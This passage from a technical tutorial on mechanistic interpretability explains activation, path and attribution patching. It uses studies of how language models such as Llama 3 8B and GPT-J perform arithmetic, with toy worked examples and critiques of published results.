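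A high score is also easier to reach with a large circuit, and this one includes most of the MLPs in Llama 3 8B. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging a circuit by both its faithfulness and its size, since recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. The small number of heads is the more striking part of Nikankin and colleagues' result.

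### From layers to neurons

Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons in the middle and late MLPs at "=" and found that few had a large effect. For each operator separately, they chose the best 200 neurons in each layer, about 1.5%. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept these neurons and replaced the activations of the others with their averages.

Many of the selected neurons respond to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. Some respond when the result falls within a certain range, like the subtraction neuron described earlier. Others respond when one operand falls within a certain range, or when both operands are odd. Nikankin and colleagues defined a set of such patterns, which they call heuristics, and matched a neuron to a heuristic if the prompts that activated it most overlapped enough with the prompts that fit the pattern. This classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons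 for each operator. They conclude that the model adds up many weak hints, none of which determines the answer alone.

A high cell on the map doesn't reveal what a component does. Some neurons depend on both operands and directly raise the logits of plausible answers. Others depend on one operand and write information that only later layers use. Disrupting either kind can lower the logit of 158 on "226 − 68 =", so the two can look the same on the map. To distinguish them, Nikankin and colleagues had to examine which prompts activated each neuron and which number tokens its output promoted.

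Feucht and colleagues tested a much smaller group in Llama 3.1 8B, the 28 neurons in layer 18 that help place sums on circles of different periods. Setting these neurons to zero reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. Within layer 18, these 28 neurons are therefore close to necessary and sufficient, although the other layers were left unchanged in both tests.

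The two accounts may be compatible. Most of the drop to 86% came from sums of two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with long periods. A neuron that detects a range such as 150 to 180 supplies the rough size that short periods leave out, so range neurons could fill this gap.

### Whether the model adds at the last token

The late MLPs at "=" stand out on the map, but this alone doesn't establish that the model adds there. Since 35 comes after 47 in the prompt, the model could in principle compute 82 at the position of 35 and copy it to "=" later. A residual-stream map can't rule this out, because in either case it would show high values at the operands in early layers and at "=" in late ones.

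Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each layer and position to pick the answer out of 1,000 numbers. The classifiers were accurate only at the last position, from layer 16 on. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) also found that the answer first became readable at the last token for problems written as symbols, text or code. But a linear classifier could miss an answer that an earlier position holds in a more complicated form.

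A patch that produces a mixed answer is better evidence. Feucht and colleagues ran "five days after Thursday" and replaced the residual stream at the last token, after layer 15, with the one from "two days after Monday". In 81% of such cases the model gave the answer that combined the new number with the old day, here Saturday. So the number had reached the last token by layer 15 but the day had not, and the model can't have finished the calculation elsewhere and copied the result across. From around layer 18, patching could transfer the complete answer. In the running example, the equivalent would be a layer where patching "=" from "47 + 35 =" into "21 + 58 =" gives 105 (47 + 58) or 56 (21 + 35).

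#### Swapping the last position or all the others

Yan tested ordinary addition in Llama 3 8B, with prompts like "Calculate: 347+415 = ". Overwriting the last position with activations from another sum never transferred that sum's answer when done at layers up to 16, but always did from layer 17 on. Overwriting all the other positions had the opposite effect.

Yan also turned off attention from a chosen layer upwards by setting its output to zero. This tests whether the last token still needs anything from the other positions:

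| Layers without attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% (by selection) |
| 17 to 32 | About 0% |
| 18 to 32 | At least 99.9% |

According to the paper's text, accuracy is essentially unchanged when the ablation starts at layer 17, but this contradicts its own table. The paper also numbers the layers from 1 to 32 in one place and from 0 to 31 in another. These inconsistencies leave the exact boundary uncertain by about a layer, but the last token's dependence on the rest of the prompt disappears very abruptly around layer 17.

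Neither the swaps nor this test shows whether the last position already holds the total, because later MLPs could add 347 and 415 without further attention.

#### Forcing the model to wait

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, used a more drastic design that rules out addition at the other positions. They modified Llama 3 8B in three stages, working mainly with sums of three numbers such as "42 + 20 + 15 =":

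1. In layers 0 to 14, no position could use the particular numbers at other positions. The researchers replaced each token's residual stream with its average over many problems that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere.
2. In layers 15 and 16, only the last token could attend to the other tokens.
3. From layer 17 on, the last token could attend only to itself. Every token could always attend to the marker at the start of the text, because blocking this severely damaged the model.

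Only the last token position ever had access to two operands, so the modified model could add only there. It still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the original model could solve. Accuracy collapsed if the waiting period was one layer longer or the transfer period was one layer shorter.

Mamidanna and colleagues call this percentage faithfulness, but it is a plain accuracy and is not comparable with Nikankin and colleagues' 0.96. The table shows this accuracy for the same three-stage design on other problems.

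| Problem | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| A − B − C | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| A − B + C | 31.2% | 96.7% |
| A + B | 85.4% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 98.7% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 71.0% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 88.7% | 77.9% |

The 31.2% isn't very informative, because the original Llama 3 8B got only 29.6% of those problems right. It is more surprising that sums of two numbers did worse than sums of three. The prompt format may be responsible, since the figure for Llama 3 8B rose from 85.4% to 100% with the prompt "The sum of A and B is". These results don't offer a similar explanation for multiplication, where half of the products that Llama 3.1 8B normally gets right came out wrong.

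The older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, fit the pattern less well. They needed seven or eight layers of transfer, starting at layer 9, instead of two, and kept only 44% to 79% of their correct answers. The result about two specific layers in Llama therefore shouldn't be generalized to all language models.

The design shows that Llama can add at the last token when it has no alternative. To check that it normally does so, Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the rest of the prompt in one layer at a time, leaving the rest of the model intact. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. The original and modified models also had similar attention patterns. The modified model still reached 95.5% accuracy on A + B + C after they removed 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding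 that very few heads matter.

The result depended on using averages. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of delaying interaction between tokens, such as copying the initial embeddings straight to layer 15 or letting each token attend only to itself and the start marker, and all four scored zero. Someone who had tried only those would have wrongly concluded that the numbers must interact in the early layers. The four methods failed because they left out general processing that the model needs.

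#### Where the studies disagree

Mamidanna and colleagues count layers from 0. If Yan's table counts from 1, its layer 17 is their layer 16, and the two studies agree on the layer after which the last token needs no more information from the other positions.

The studies still disagree about how the operands reach the last position. On three-number sums, Mamidanna and colleagues found that a head in layer 16 attends to the first operand, while heads in layer 15 attend to the second and third. If two-number sums work in the same way, the last position has the second operand (35) but not the first (47) between these layers. Overwriting either the last position or all the others would then give a mixed sum, so neither patch should transfer the whole answer. But Yan reports about 99% success for the other positions up to the switch, which makes such a layer unlikely. Feucht and colleagues' weekday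 results, in Llama 3.1 8B, support the view that the operands arrive at different layers. Yan counted only complete transfers, so recording how often each patch gives a mixed sum at each layer would help settle this.

Word problems and Python code are clearer exceptions. With "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have", the three-stage version of Llama 3 8B kept only 0.5% of its correct answers, and with a short Python program it kept 0.1%. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs additional components to understand such prompts. The model may also move the numbers through intermediate words before they reach the last token, which their restrictions block.

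## Path patching: measuring one route through the model

An ordinary patch changes one component's output and lets that change affect everything after it. An attention head that only carries 47 to the "=" position can therefore change the answer as much as a late MLP that raises the logit of 82, because the MLP's output depends on the head's. The two components then look equally bright on a heatmap of patching effects. Path patching distinguishes them by letting a change reach only one chosen destination.

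Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to work out how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about John and Mary.

### The procedure

The experimenter chooses a sender, whose output will change, and a receiver, the only place where the change may arrive. With "41 + 35 =" as the counterfactual and the disrupting direction, the steps are:

1. Run the model on "47 + 35 =" and on "41 + 35 =", and store the activations from both runs.
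2. Run "47 + 35 =" again, replacing the sender's output with its value from "41 + 35 =". Hold the other components at their stored values from "47 + 35 =", so that they can't react. This is called freezing.
3. Record the input that the receiver gets in this run. It differs from normal only by what the sender contributed.
4. Run "47 + 35 =" once more, giving the receiver the recorded input and letting everything after it compute as usual. Measure the change in the logit difference.

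If the receiver is the logits, step 2 already gives the result. The receiver can also be one of an attention head's three inputs: the query, which determines what the head looks for; the key, which determines which positions match; or the value, which supplies the information it copies. Wang and colleagues first found the heads that write the name to the logits. They then made those heads' queries the receiver and found four earlier heads that reduce their attention to the repeated name.

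### Direct and total effects

Take a toy model with one attention head, H, which brings the first operand to "=", and one late MLP, M, which does the addition. H feeds both M and the logits. Let h be H's output, m(h) the output that M produces from it, and D(h, m) the resulting logit difference. With primes for values from "41 + 35 =", the effects of changing H are

$$\text{total} = D(h, m(h)) - D(h', m(h'))$$

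$$\text{direct} = D(h, m(h)) - D(h', m(h))$$

$$\text{through M} = D(h, m(h)) - D(h, m(h'))$$

Here are some made-up figures, where the logit difference is the logit of 82 minus the logit of 76:

| Change to the run on "47 + 35 =" | Logit difference | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6 | 0 |
| Ordinary patch of H | −6 | 12 |
| Ordinary patch of M | −5 | 11 |
| H to the logits, with M frozen | +5 | 1 |
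| H to M, then on to the logits | −5 | 11 |

Only 1 point of H's 12-point effect reaches the logits directly, while M's whole effect is direct, even though ordinary patching gives the two almost equal scores. The effects through H's two routes add up to 12 here because the toy model is simple. They may not add up in a real model, where later components interact and the final normalisation rescales everything.

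Some direct effects are zero by design. Freezing the later attention heads prevents a change at the position of 47 from reaching "=", where the model predicts the next token. The first-layer MLPs at the operands therefore have no direct effect on the logits, even though they stood out on the ordinary patching maps of GPT-J and Llama 3 8B.

Freezing also prevents backup heads from compensating. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three main heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over, but path patching from each of the three to the logits caused a large drop. Path patching is closer to measuring what a head normally contributes, while the ordinary patch measures the effect of losing the head after other heads have compensated.

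### Direct effects in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, compared the two kinds of effect on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. Patching just 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads at the last token had 84% of the effect of patching them all. They sorted these 20 heads partly by the ratio of direct to total effect:

- Eleven heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, attend to the operands and act mainly through later MLPs.
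- Five heads, mostly in layers 24 to 26, take the sum from earlier MLPs and write it to the logits.
- Four heads in layers 15 to 18 do some of both.

Because the ratio helped to define the groups, it can't also be evidence of what they do. In a separate, more informative test, Kantamneni and Tegmark took one of the operand heads as the sender and each later component as the receiver, and blocked routes through any other head or MLP. The head mostly affected MLPs.

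The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 acted mainly through later components, while those in layers 19 to 27 wrote more directly to the logits. Some increase in direct effect with depth is inevitable, since an MLP in the last layer has no later component to act through. But the important neurons also changed at layer 19, from responding mainly to the separate operands to responding mainly to their sum.

This helps explain why the peak moved from layers 19–20 down to layers 14–18 in Stolfo and colleagues' same-result test. Layers 14–18 probably combine the operands, and layers 19–20 turn the sum into an answer.

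### The search for arithmetic heads in LLaMA 2

Zhang and colleagues used path patching on arithmetic in 2024, with the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2. They generated 10,000 addition sentences from 36 templates. Some were bare sums, and others were about collections of objects or a war lasting a certain number of years. They kept the sentences that the model completed correctly and patched in activations from versions without the operation, such as "42 nothing 34".

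Each attention head at the last token took a turn as the sender, with the logits as the receiver. Fewer than 5% of heads had a noteworthy effect. In the 7B model, which has 1,024 heads, the important ones were mostly in layers 12 to 17. The MLPs up to layer 16 had almost no effect, and those after layer 17 changed the answer's logit by about 10%. (The arbitrary zero point of the logit scale affects these percentages too.)

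Disabling the important heads then reduced accuracy by around 70%. In the 7B model, disabling only the top ten reduced it by 69%. Accuracy also fell outside the generated sentences, dropping 22.9 percentage points from 34.7% on SVAMP, a set of school word problems. But accuracy on a humanities test only fell from 42.9% to 42.6%, so the damage was fairly specific to arithmetic.

In this second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with averages and let the change affect the rest of the model. Unlike path patching, this tests the heads' total importance. It confirms that the heads are necessary for sums, but not that they act directly on the logits.

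### Whether to freeze the MLPs

The paper describes its path patching in two incompatible ways. The algorithm in the main text changes one node and keeps every other node at its original value. Taken literally, this includes the residual connections, so no patch could have any effect. The version in the appendix freezes only the other attention heads and lets the MLPs recompute, as Wang and colleagues did.

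In the toy model, the algorithm's version gives H an effect of 1, because M can't respond to the changed operand. The appendix's version gives 12, the same as an ordinary patch, because M recomputes and there are no other heads to freeze. Both results are called the effect of H on the logits.

Wang and colleagues had less reason to worry about this. They were studying how attention heads pass names along, and GPT-2 Small still did well when they disabled any single MLP after the first layer, though not when they disabled all of them. But in arithmetic, the MLPs seem to do most of the calculation. A head in layer 12 of LLaMA2-7B has 20 MLPs after it, and a change can pass through any combination of them. The appendix's version combines all 2²⁰ routes, more than a million, into one "direct" effect.

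Zhang and colleagues' results fit the appendix better. One of their strongest heads, head 22 in layer 12, attends mainly to operands. If the MLPs had been frozen, this head would have had to promote the answer directly, five layers before the MLPs that supposedly calculate it. That is possible because their score would also reward a head that promoted digits in general. But it is more likely that the head supplies operands and the recomputed MLPs calculate the answer from them. The finding that few heads matter holds under either explanation, but it doesn't show that those heads write the answer.

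Later papers haven't settled on one convention, so the "direct effects" they report may not be comparable. Kantamneni and Tegmark count an effect that passes through a later MLP as indirect. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), a study of how models choose pronouns, also restores all later components to their original values.

### Working backwards from the answer

Testing every connection is rarely practical, so researchers usually start at the logits, find the strongest senders, and make those the next receivers. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* did this for the task in which every example's answer is one too high. In Gemma 2 9B, ten heads changed the normalised logit difference by more than 2% when patched to the logits, and one of them, head 7 in layer 39, changed it by 27%. When that head's value was the receiver, three earlier heads stood out. At each example's answer,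 these heads attend to the preceding "=", where the model would have expected the ordinary sum.

This suggests that the earlier heads may register that "1 + 1 =" led to 3 and not 2, and that head 39.7 may then bring that difference to the final question. An ordinary map could show that all these heads matter, but not that the three earlier ones feed into head 39.7's value. The search results depend on the threshold, though. Three other heads fell between 1% and 2%, but a further test showed that they also helped to add one. One of them lowers the logit of the unshifted answer, which is the mistake the model needs to avoid.

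Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, used the same approach on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". Their counterfactuals swapped the two numbers, which reverses the answer without changing which digits appear. In Qwen 2.5 3B, they used ordinary patching to identify heads 5 and 7 in layer 24, which had normalised effects of 0.37 and 0.20. They then made these heads the receivers and tried every other head as a sender. Head 12 in layer 20 had the largest effect through each receiver, at 0.149 for head 5 and 0.105 for head 7.

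They then used single neurons as receivers. Head 5 contributed most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and head 7 to one that promotes "No". So the signal seems to split in two after layer 20, which the ordinary map couldn't show.

Bhardia and colleagues report a similar structure in all the Qwen models they tested, but the evidence is stronger for some models than for others. In Qwen3 1.7B, the corresponding connections were even stronger, at 0.246 and 0.153. In Qwen3 4B, ordinary patching identified head 5 in layer 22, but the only layer 22 head in the published list of strongest connections is head 6, and none of its connections exceeds 0.019. Either the list has the wrong head number or the search followed the wrong head.

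They didn't run path patching on Llama 3 8B or Gemma 2 9B because no small set of heads stood out clearly enough to serve as receivers. That reason is sensible for Gemma, whose top three heads scored 0.083, 0.070 and 0.068. It is less convincing for Llama, where the top head scored 0.23 and the next 0.09, a wider gap than in Qwen 2.5 7B, where they did run path patching.

### Testing a whole set of routes

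Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the technique to any number of routes at once. When one component feeds several others, they treat it as several copies, so that each route can have its own input. The experimenter then proposes a set of important routes, gives those the original prompt, and gives all the others the counterfactual. If U is the average change in the output and T is the average change when every route receives the counterfactual, then

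$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{U}{T}$$

One test of path patching used a two-layer model that continues repeated text by copying what came next the first time. The textbook explanation, expressed as a small set of routes, accounted for only 28.2% of the behaviour. Adding routes in several rounds raised the share to 73.5%. A diagram of a few strong connections can therefore leave most of the behaviour unexplained.

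A high score shows that the proposed routes are sufficient, but the list may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any set containing a majority would fully explain the behaviour, even though the other components also contribute.

### What path patching costs

The number of connections grows very quickly. At a single token position, LLaMA2-7B has about 508,000 pairs of attention heads in different layers, or 1.5 million connections if queries, keys and values are counted separately. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studies how models detect arithmetic errors. Its circuits of 100 to 900 connections made up less than 0.1% of the total, and the connections' effects had to be estimated from gradients.

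*APP* (2025) proposes pruning the model for the task first, so that fewer components remain to test. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used path patching to find four groups of attention heads one after another. A stepwise search requires fewer tests than checking every connection, but if it works backwards from the logits, it misses any route whose last connection looks weak.

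Freezing also creates states that no real prompt produces. In the toy model's direct-effect run, H supplies 41 while M still behaves as if it had received 47. An ordinary patch can also cause conflicts, but later components can adjust to them. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on a small transformer that classifies particle-physics data, found that four of the six heads in its circuit had negative direct effects. The paper attributes this to inserting one head's activation without the earlier signal it depends on. The heads might instead suppress the right answer, and the direct effects alone can't distinguish these explanations.

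### When to add it to an ordinary map

Path patching is useful once ordinary activation patching has narrowed the candidates to a few components and the remaining question is how they connect. For example, it can test whether an MLP with a large patching effect writes the answer directly or computes something that a later MLP uses. It can also reveal heads that ordinary patching misses because backup heads compensate for them. It adds little if the question is only which layers or positions matter, and a full search over paths is a poor way to start on an unfamiliar model.

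For arithmetic, the most useful addition is probably to measure each important head's effect on the logits twice, once with the later MLPs frozen and once without, keeping the other heads frozen both times. The difference shows how much of the effect depends on the later MLPs. H's effect would be 1 with those MLPs frozen and 12 without, which indicates that H supplies operands to them. The second measurement takes one extra run per prompt pair.

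## Attribution patching: estimating effects from gradients

Exact patching needs one run of the model for every cell of the map. That is manageable for whole layers, but Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 MLPs, so patching every neuron at every position of "47 + 35 =" would take about 1.8 million runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all of these effects in only a few passes through the model. The estimates can be badly wrong, though some of the errors are predictable.

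### Deriving the estimate

Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt and a' its activation on the counterfactual. Let M(a) be the metric in the original run when the component outputs a. The exact effect of a patch in the disrupting direction is M(a') − M(a).

The gradient of M with respect to a gives the rate at which the metric changes when each number in a changes slightly. If the metric kept changing at that rate all the way from a to a', the effect would be

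$$M(a') - M(a) \;\approx\; (a' - a)\cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{original run}}$$

Suppose the activation has two numbers, which change from (2, 1) to (1, 3), and the gradient of the logit difference is (3, −0.5). The estimate is (−1)(3) + (2)(−0.5) = −4, so the patch should lower the logit difference by about 4. In the restoring direction, the gradient comes from the counterfactual run and the difference is a − a'.

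A backward pass, which is also used to train neural networks, computes the gradients for every activation in the model at once. Attribution patching therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many components there are. Estimating the effect of every neuron over 100 pairs takes 300 passes, instead of the more than 180 million needed to patch each neuron separately. The reduction is greater for larger models and longer prompts. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron patches for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

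The metric needs a useful gradient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out that the KL divergence from the unpatched output doesn't have one. This divergence is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so the unpatched run is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero and every component gets a score of zero.

Probability is nearly as bad in the restoring direction. If 82 has a probability of 0.001 on "21 + 58 =", the gradient with respect to its logit is also about 0.001. The estimated effect of a patch that raises this logit by 6 is then 0.006, but the probability actually rises to 0.29, an increase almost 50 times larger. The logit difference is safer because it doesn't flatten out like this.

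### Components and connections

The same method can score a connection between two components. For a sender u and a receiver v, the change in u's output stays the same, but the gradient is now taken at v's input:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u)\cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}$$

This is a gradient version of path patching, usually called edge attribution patching. In the toy model with head H and a late MLP, the connection from H to the MLP would score about 11 and the one from H to the logits about 1. H's score is their sum, 12, because its output reaches the rest of the model only through such connections.

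*Beyond Patching* instead scores a component by adding the absolute values of its connections' scores. If a head raises the logit difference by 5 through one connection and lowers it by 5 through another, this method gives it a score of 10, whereas its ordinary score would be 0. Both scores are informative, but only the ordinary one estimates the effect of patching the head.

### When the gradient is flat

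Attribution patching's linear estimate can be inaccurate when the output is a nonlinear function of the activation. For example, if the output is max(0, a − 1) and a patch changes a from 0 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 2. But the function is flat at a = 0, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both 0.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations:

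$$M(a') - M(a) \;\approx\; (a' - a)\cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a_z}$$

With five midpoints, a takes the values 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7. The gradient is 0 at the first two and 1 at the other three, so its average is 0.6. The estimate is therefore 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

| | a goes from 0 to 3 | a goes from 3 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | +2 | −2 |
| Gradient at the starting point | 0 | −3 |
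| Average over five midpoints | +1.8 | −1.8 |

The simple gradient estimate misses the effect completely in one direction and overstates it by 50% in the other. A map of these estimates can therefore differ between restoring and disrupting even where exact patching would give effects of the same size.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applied integrated gradients to connections. The experimenter blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. With Z blends, this takes Z times as many gradient calculations as the simple estimate. Averaging over blends also makes the KL divergence usable, since most of the blends lie away from the point where its gradient is zero.

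Another version blends the activations inside the model, one layer at a time, instead of the embeddings. Mueller and colleagues used five steps for each version. In a 32-layer model, that takes 5 gradient calculations for embeddings and about 160 for activations.

Neither version is certain to give the exact effect of a single patch, even with unlimited steps. The average would become exact if only one component's activation moved along the path while the rest of the original run stayed fixed. But blending the embeddings changes every activation in the model, and blending a layer changes all the components in that layer. A blend of the embeddings of 47 and 21 also may not resemble any number in the model's training data.

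### Why arithmetic may be a hard case

Neurons that respond only to certain ranges of numbers, like those Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, could produce this kind of error. This is an inference from how the neurons behave, and none of the accuracy tests described below used arithmetic prompts.

In the restoring direction, the model runs on "226 − 188 =" (38) and receives activations from "226 − 68 =" (158). The neuron that becomes active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 therefore starts out inactive. Its own score should still be reasonable, because its output adds almost linearly to the logits. Kramár and colleagues measure neurons at their output for a similar reason.

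The attention head that brings the second operand to "=" is more likely to get a wrong score. Restoring that head would activate the neuron, but almost no gradient flows back through an inactive neuron, so the estimate leaves out that part of the head's effect. In the disrupting direction, the neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 is active and has a gradient, but any neurons that respond to results near 38 are inactive, so the estimate misses their contribution instead.

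If this is right, gradient estimates should understate the effects of components that carry operands more than the effects of those that write the answer. They should also be more accurate for close pairs, such as 226 − 68 and 226 − 67, because changing one prompt to the other switches fewer neurons on or off. Llama's neurons have a smooth activation function, so the gradients of neurons that are off would be small rather than exactly zero. Exact patches on a few dozen heads would be enough to test both predictions.

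### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components and proposed a fix for each. They call the resulting method AtP\*.

The first is saturated attention. A head divides its attention among the earlier tokens with a softmax, which is nearly flat when one token gets almost all the attention. Suppose a head gives 99.75% of its attention to 47, and patching its query would reduce this to 12%. If the head attends to only two tokens, the patch lowers the score of 47 relative to the other token from 6 to −2. The gradient at the starting point is about 0.0025, so the estimated fall is 8 × 0.0025, or 2 percentage points, while the true fall is 88 points.

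The repair recalculates the attention weights exactly, using the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, the repair accounted for most of the improvement on attention components.

This problem is probably less serious when only the operands change. A head that attends to the first operand can attend to the same position in "47 + 35 =" and "21 + 58 =", so its attention weights may barely change. They are more likely to change when the experimenter replaces or removes the operator.

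The second reason is cancellation. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 5 directly but lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, which is ten times too small. The same error would hardly matter if the two parts had the same sign. Late MLPs that suppress the leading answer could cause this kind of cancellation in any task.

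To reduce such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute estimates. Suppose the model in this example has 32 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 30 gives 0.05. The formula divides the total of 6.5 by 31, which gives 0.21. That is still less than half the true effect, but the head now ranks much higher and is more likely to get an exact test.

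Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using prompts about names, cities and the choice between "a" and "an", and a random pair of texts. They counted how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer runs than all the alternatives, including patching components in groups, and did only slightly worse on the random texts than on closely matched prompts. The tests only compared rankings, so they don't show that a cell with an estimate of 0.4 has twice the effect of one with 0.2.

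For averages over many prompts, the AtP* paper recommends the attention repair for heads and the plain estimate for neurons, because cancellations tend to depend on the prompt. It expresses less confidence about whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change and the straight-line approximation is likely to be worse.

### MIB's arithmetic results

Mueller and colleagues compared several of these methods on addition and subtraction in Llama 3.1 8B. They used each method to score the model's components or connections, then built circuits of ten sizes from the top-scoring ones, ranging from 0.1% to 100% of all connections. To calculate each circuit's faithfulness, f, they replaced the activations outside it with those from a counterfactual prompt. They used the same formula as Nikankin and colleagues, but with the logit difference in place of the quotient of two logits. A circuit with f =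 1 has the same logit difference as the full model.

Two scores summarise f over all circuit sizes. If k is the share of connections in the circuit, the circuit-model distance and the circuit performance ratio are

$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk$$

The best possible distance is 0. A higher performance ratio is better, and it can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

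| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Connections, integrated gradients (blended embeddings) | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Connections, integrated gradients (blended activations) | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Connections, simple gradient | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Connections, simple gradient, average activations in place of the counterfactual's | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Components, integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Components, simple gradient | 0.28 | 0.27 |
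| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A method would get the random score of 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 50% of the model's connections and everything at 100%. Half of the integral covers circuits with more than half of the connections, so the distance depends little on how well small circuits perform. A method that recovered nothing with 0.5% of the connections and everything with 1% would still have a distance that rounds to 0.01. The difference between 0.00 and 0.01 could therefore be substantial for anyone who wants a circuit small enough to study.

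The performance ratio separates the two connection methods much more clearly, at 0.99 and 0.55, partly because Mueller and colleagues built the circuits differently for each metric. For the distance, they chose the connections with the largest scores regardless of sign, and for the performance ratio, those with the most positive scores. A helpful connection with a large score of the wrong sign would be among the first chosen for the distance and among the last for the performance ratio. Most likely, the simple gradient finds the connections that matter but often gets the sign of their effects wrong.

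Arad and colleagues report a later entry that reached a performance ratio of 1.04 on arithmetic. It kept only connections whose scores had a consistent sign across samples, and combined connections with strongly positive scores with others chosen by the size of their scores.

Average activations do worse than counterfactual ones partly because the benchmark tests circuits using counterfactual activations, which gives an advantage to methods that also use them to search for circuits.

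#### Why component scores look worse

The benchmark measures a circuit's size in connections, and including a component counts as including all of its outgoing connections. If an attention head has 1,000 outgoing connections and only three matter, a method that selects connections can include just those three, while a method that selects components must include all 1,000. Mueller and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring individual dimensions of each component's output, each of which counts as a small fraction of the component's connections. Component circuits still can't be as sparse, so the scores of 0.18 and 0.28 aren't evidence that gradients estimate the effects of components less accurately than those of connections.

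#### No comparison with exact effects

Mueller and colleagues left out methods that would have taken more than a week to run, including exact patching of every connection in Llama 3.1 8B. The table therefore shows how well the estimates select circuits for arithmetic, but not how close they are to the true effects.

On sentences like the one about John and Mary, exact patching was feasible in smaller models. It had a distance of 0.02 in GPT-2 Small, close to the 0.03 for both gradient methods. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, its distance was 0.49, compared with 0.15 for the simple gradient and 0.02 for integrated gradients. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it was so slow, which may explain some of the gap. They also note that the effect of patching each connection alone may not predict the effect of patching many together, so a method can estimate single patches poorly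 and still choose good circuits. Even a perfect circuit score doesn't establish what information the connections transmit, as the same benchmark's failure to isolate a carry shows.

### Whether the estimates support maps by position

The formula gives a separate estimate for each token position. Kramár and colleagues keep these estimates separate, but many circuit studies don't. Li and Subramani sum over positions. Mueller and colleagues define a node without a token position (for example, the layer 5 MLP), so their circuits appear to include or exclude each connection across the whole prompt. Their results are good evidence that gradients can find connections that matter for arithmetic, but they don't test whether gradients find the right positions.

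Summing effects over positions can also distort the ranking. If an MLP raises the logit difference by 3 at "=" and lowers it by 3 at the second operand, its total is 0, and a search that uses only totals would discard it. Small effects can also add up, so a connection with an effect of 0.5 at each of ten positions outranks one with an effect of 4 at a single position.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both distortions in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Summing scores over positions before taking absolute values, rather than after, changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. Using different samples of the data with the same method changed only 3.9%. To test for the opposite error, they ranked connections by their largest effect at any position instead of by their total, which changed 17.5% of the top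 1%.

Their own method scores each position separately and adds the connections that run between positions. The usual connection formula doesn't cover these because it only works when the sender and receiver are at the same position. To score the route from 47 to "=" through one head, they would recalculate the head's output at "=" with only the key or value at 47 changed, and multiply the change in output by the gradient. Like the repair for saturated attention, this calculates the attention step exactly.

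On all three tasks, the position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer connections than circuits that ignore position. They were orders of magnitude smaller on the task where GPT-2 Small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Some of the difference comes from how connections are counted, since a circuit that ignores position must include a connection at every position even if it is needed at only one. But including connections only where they are needed is also the practical advantage of specifying positions. None of the tasks was arithmetic, though the one about years is fairly close.

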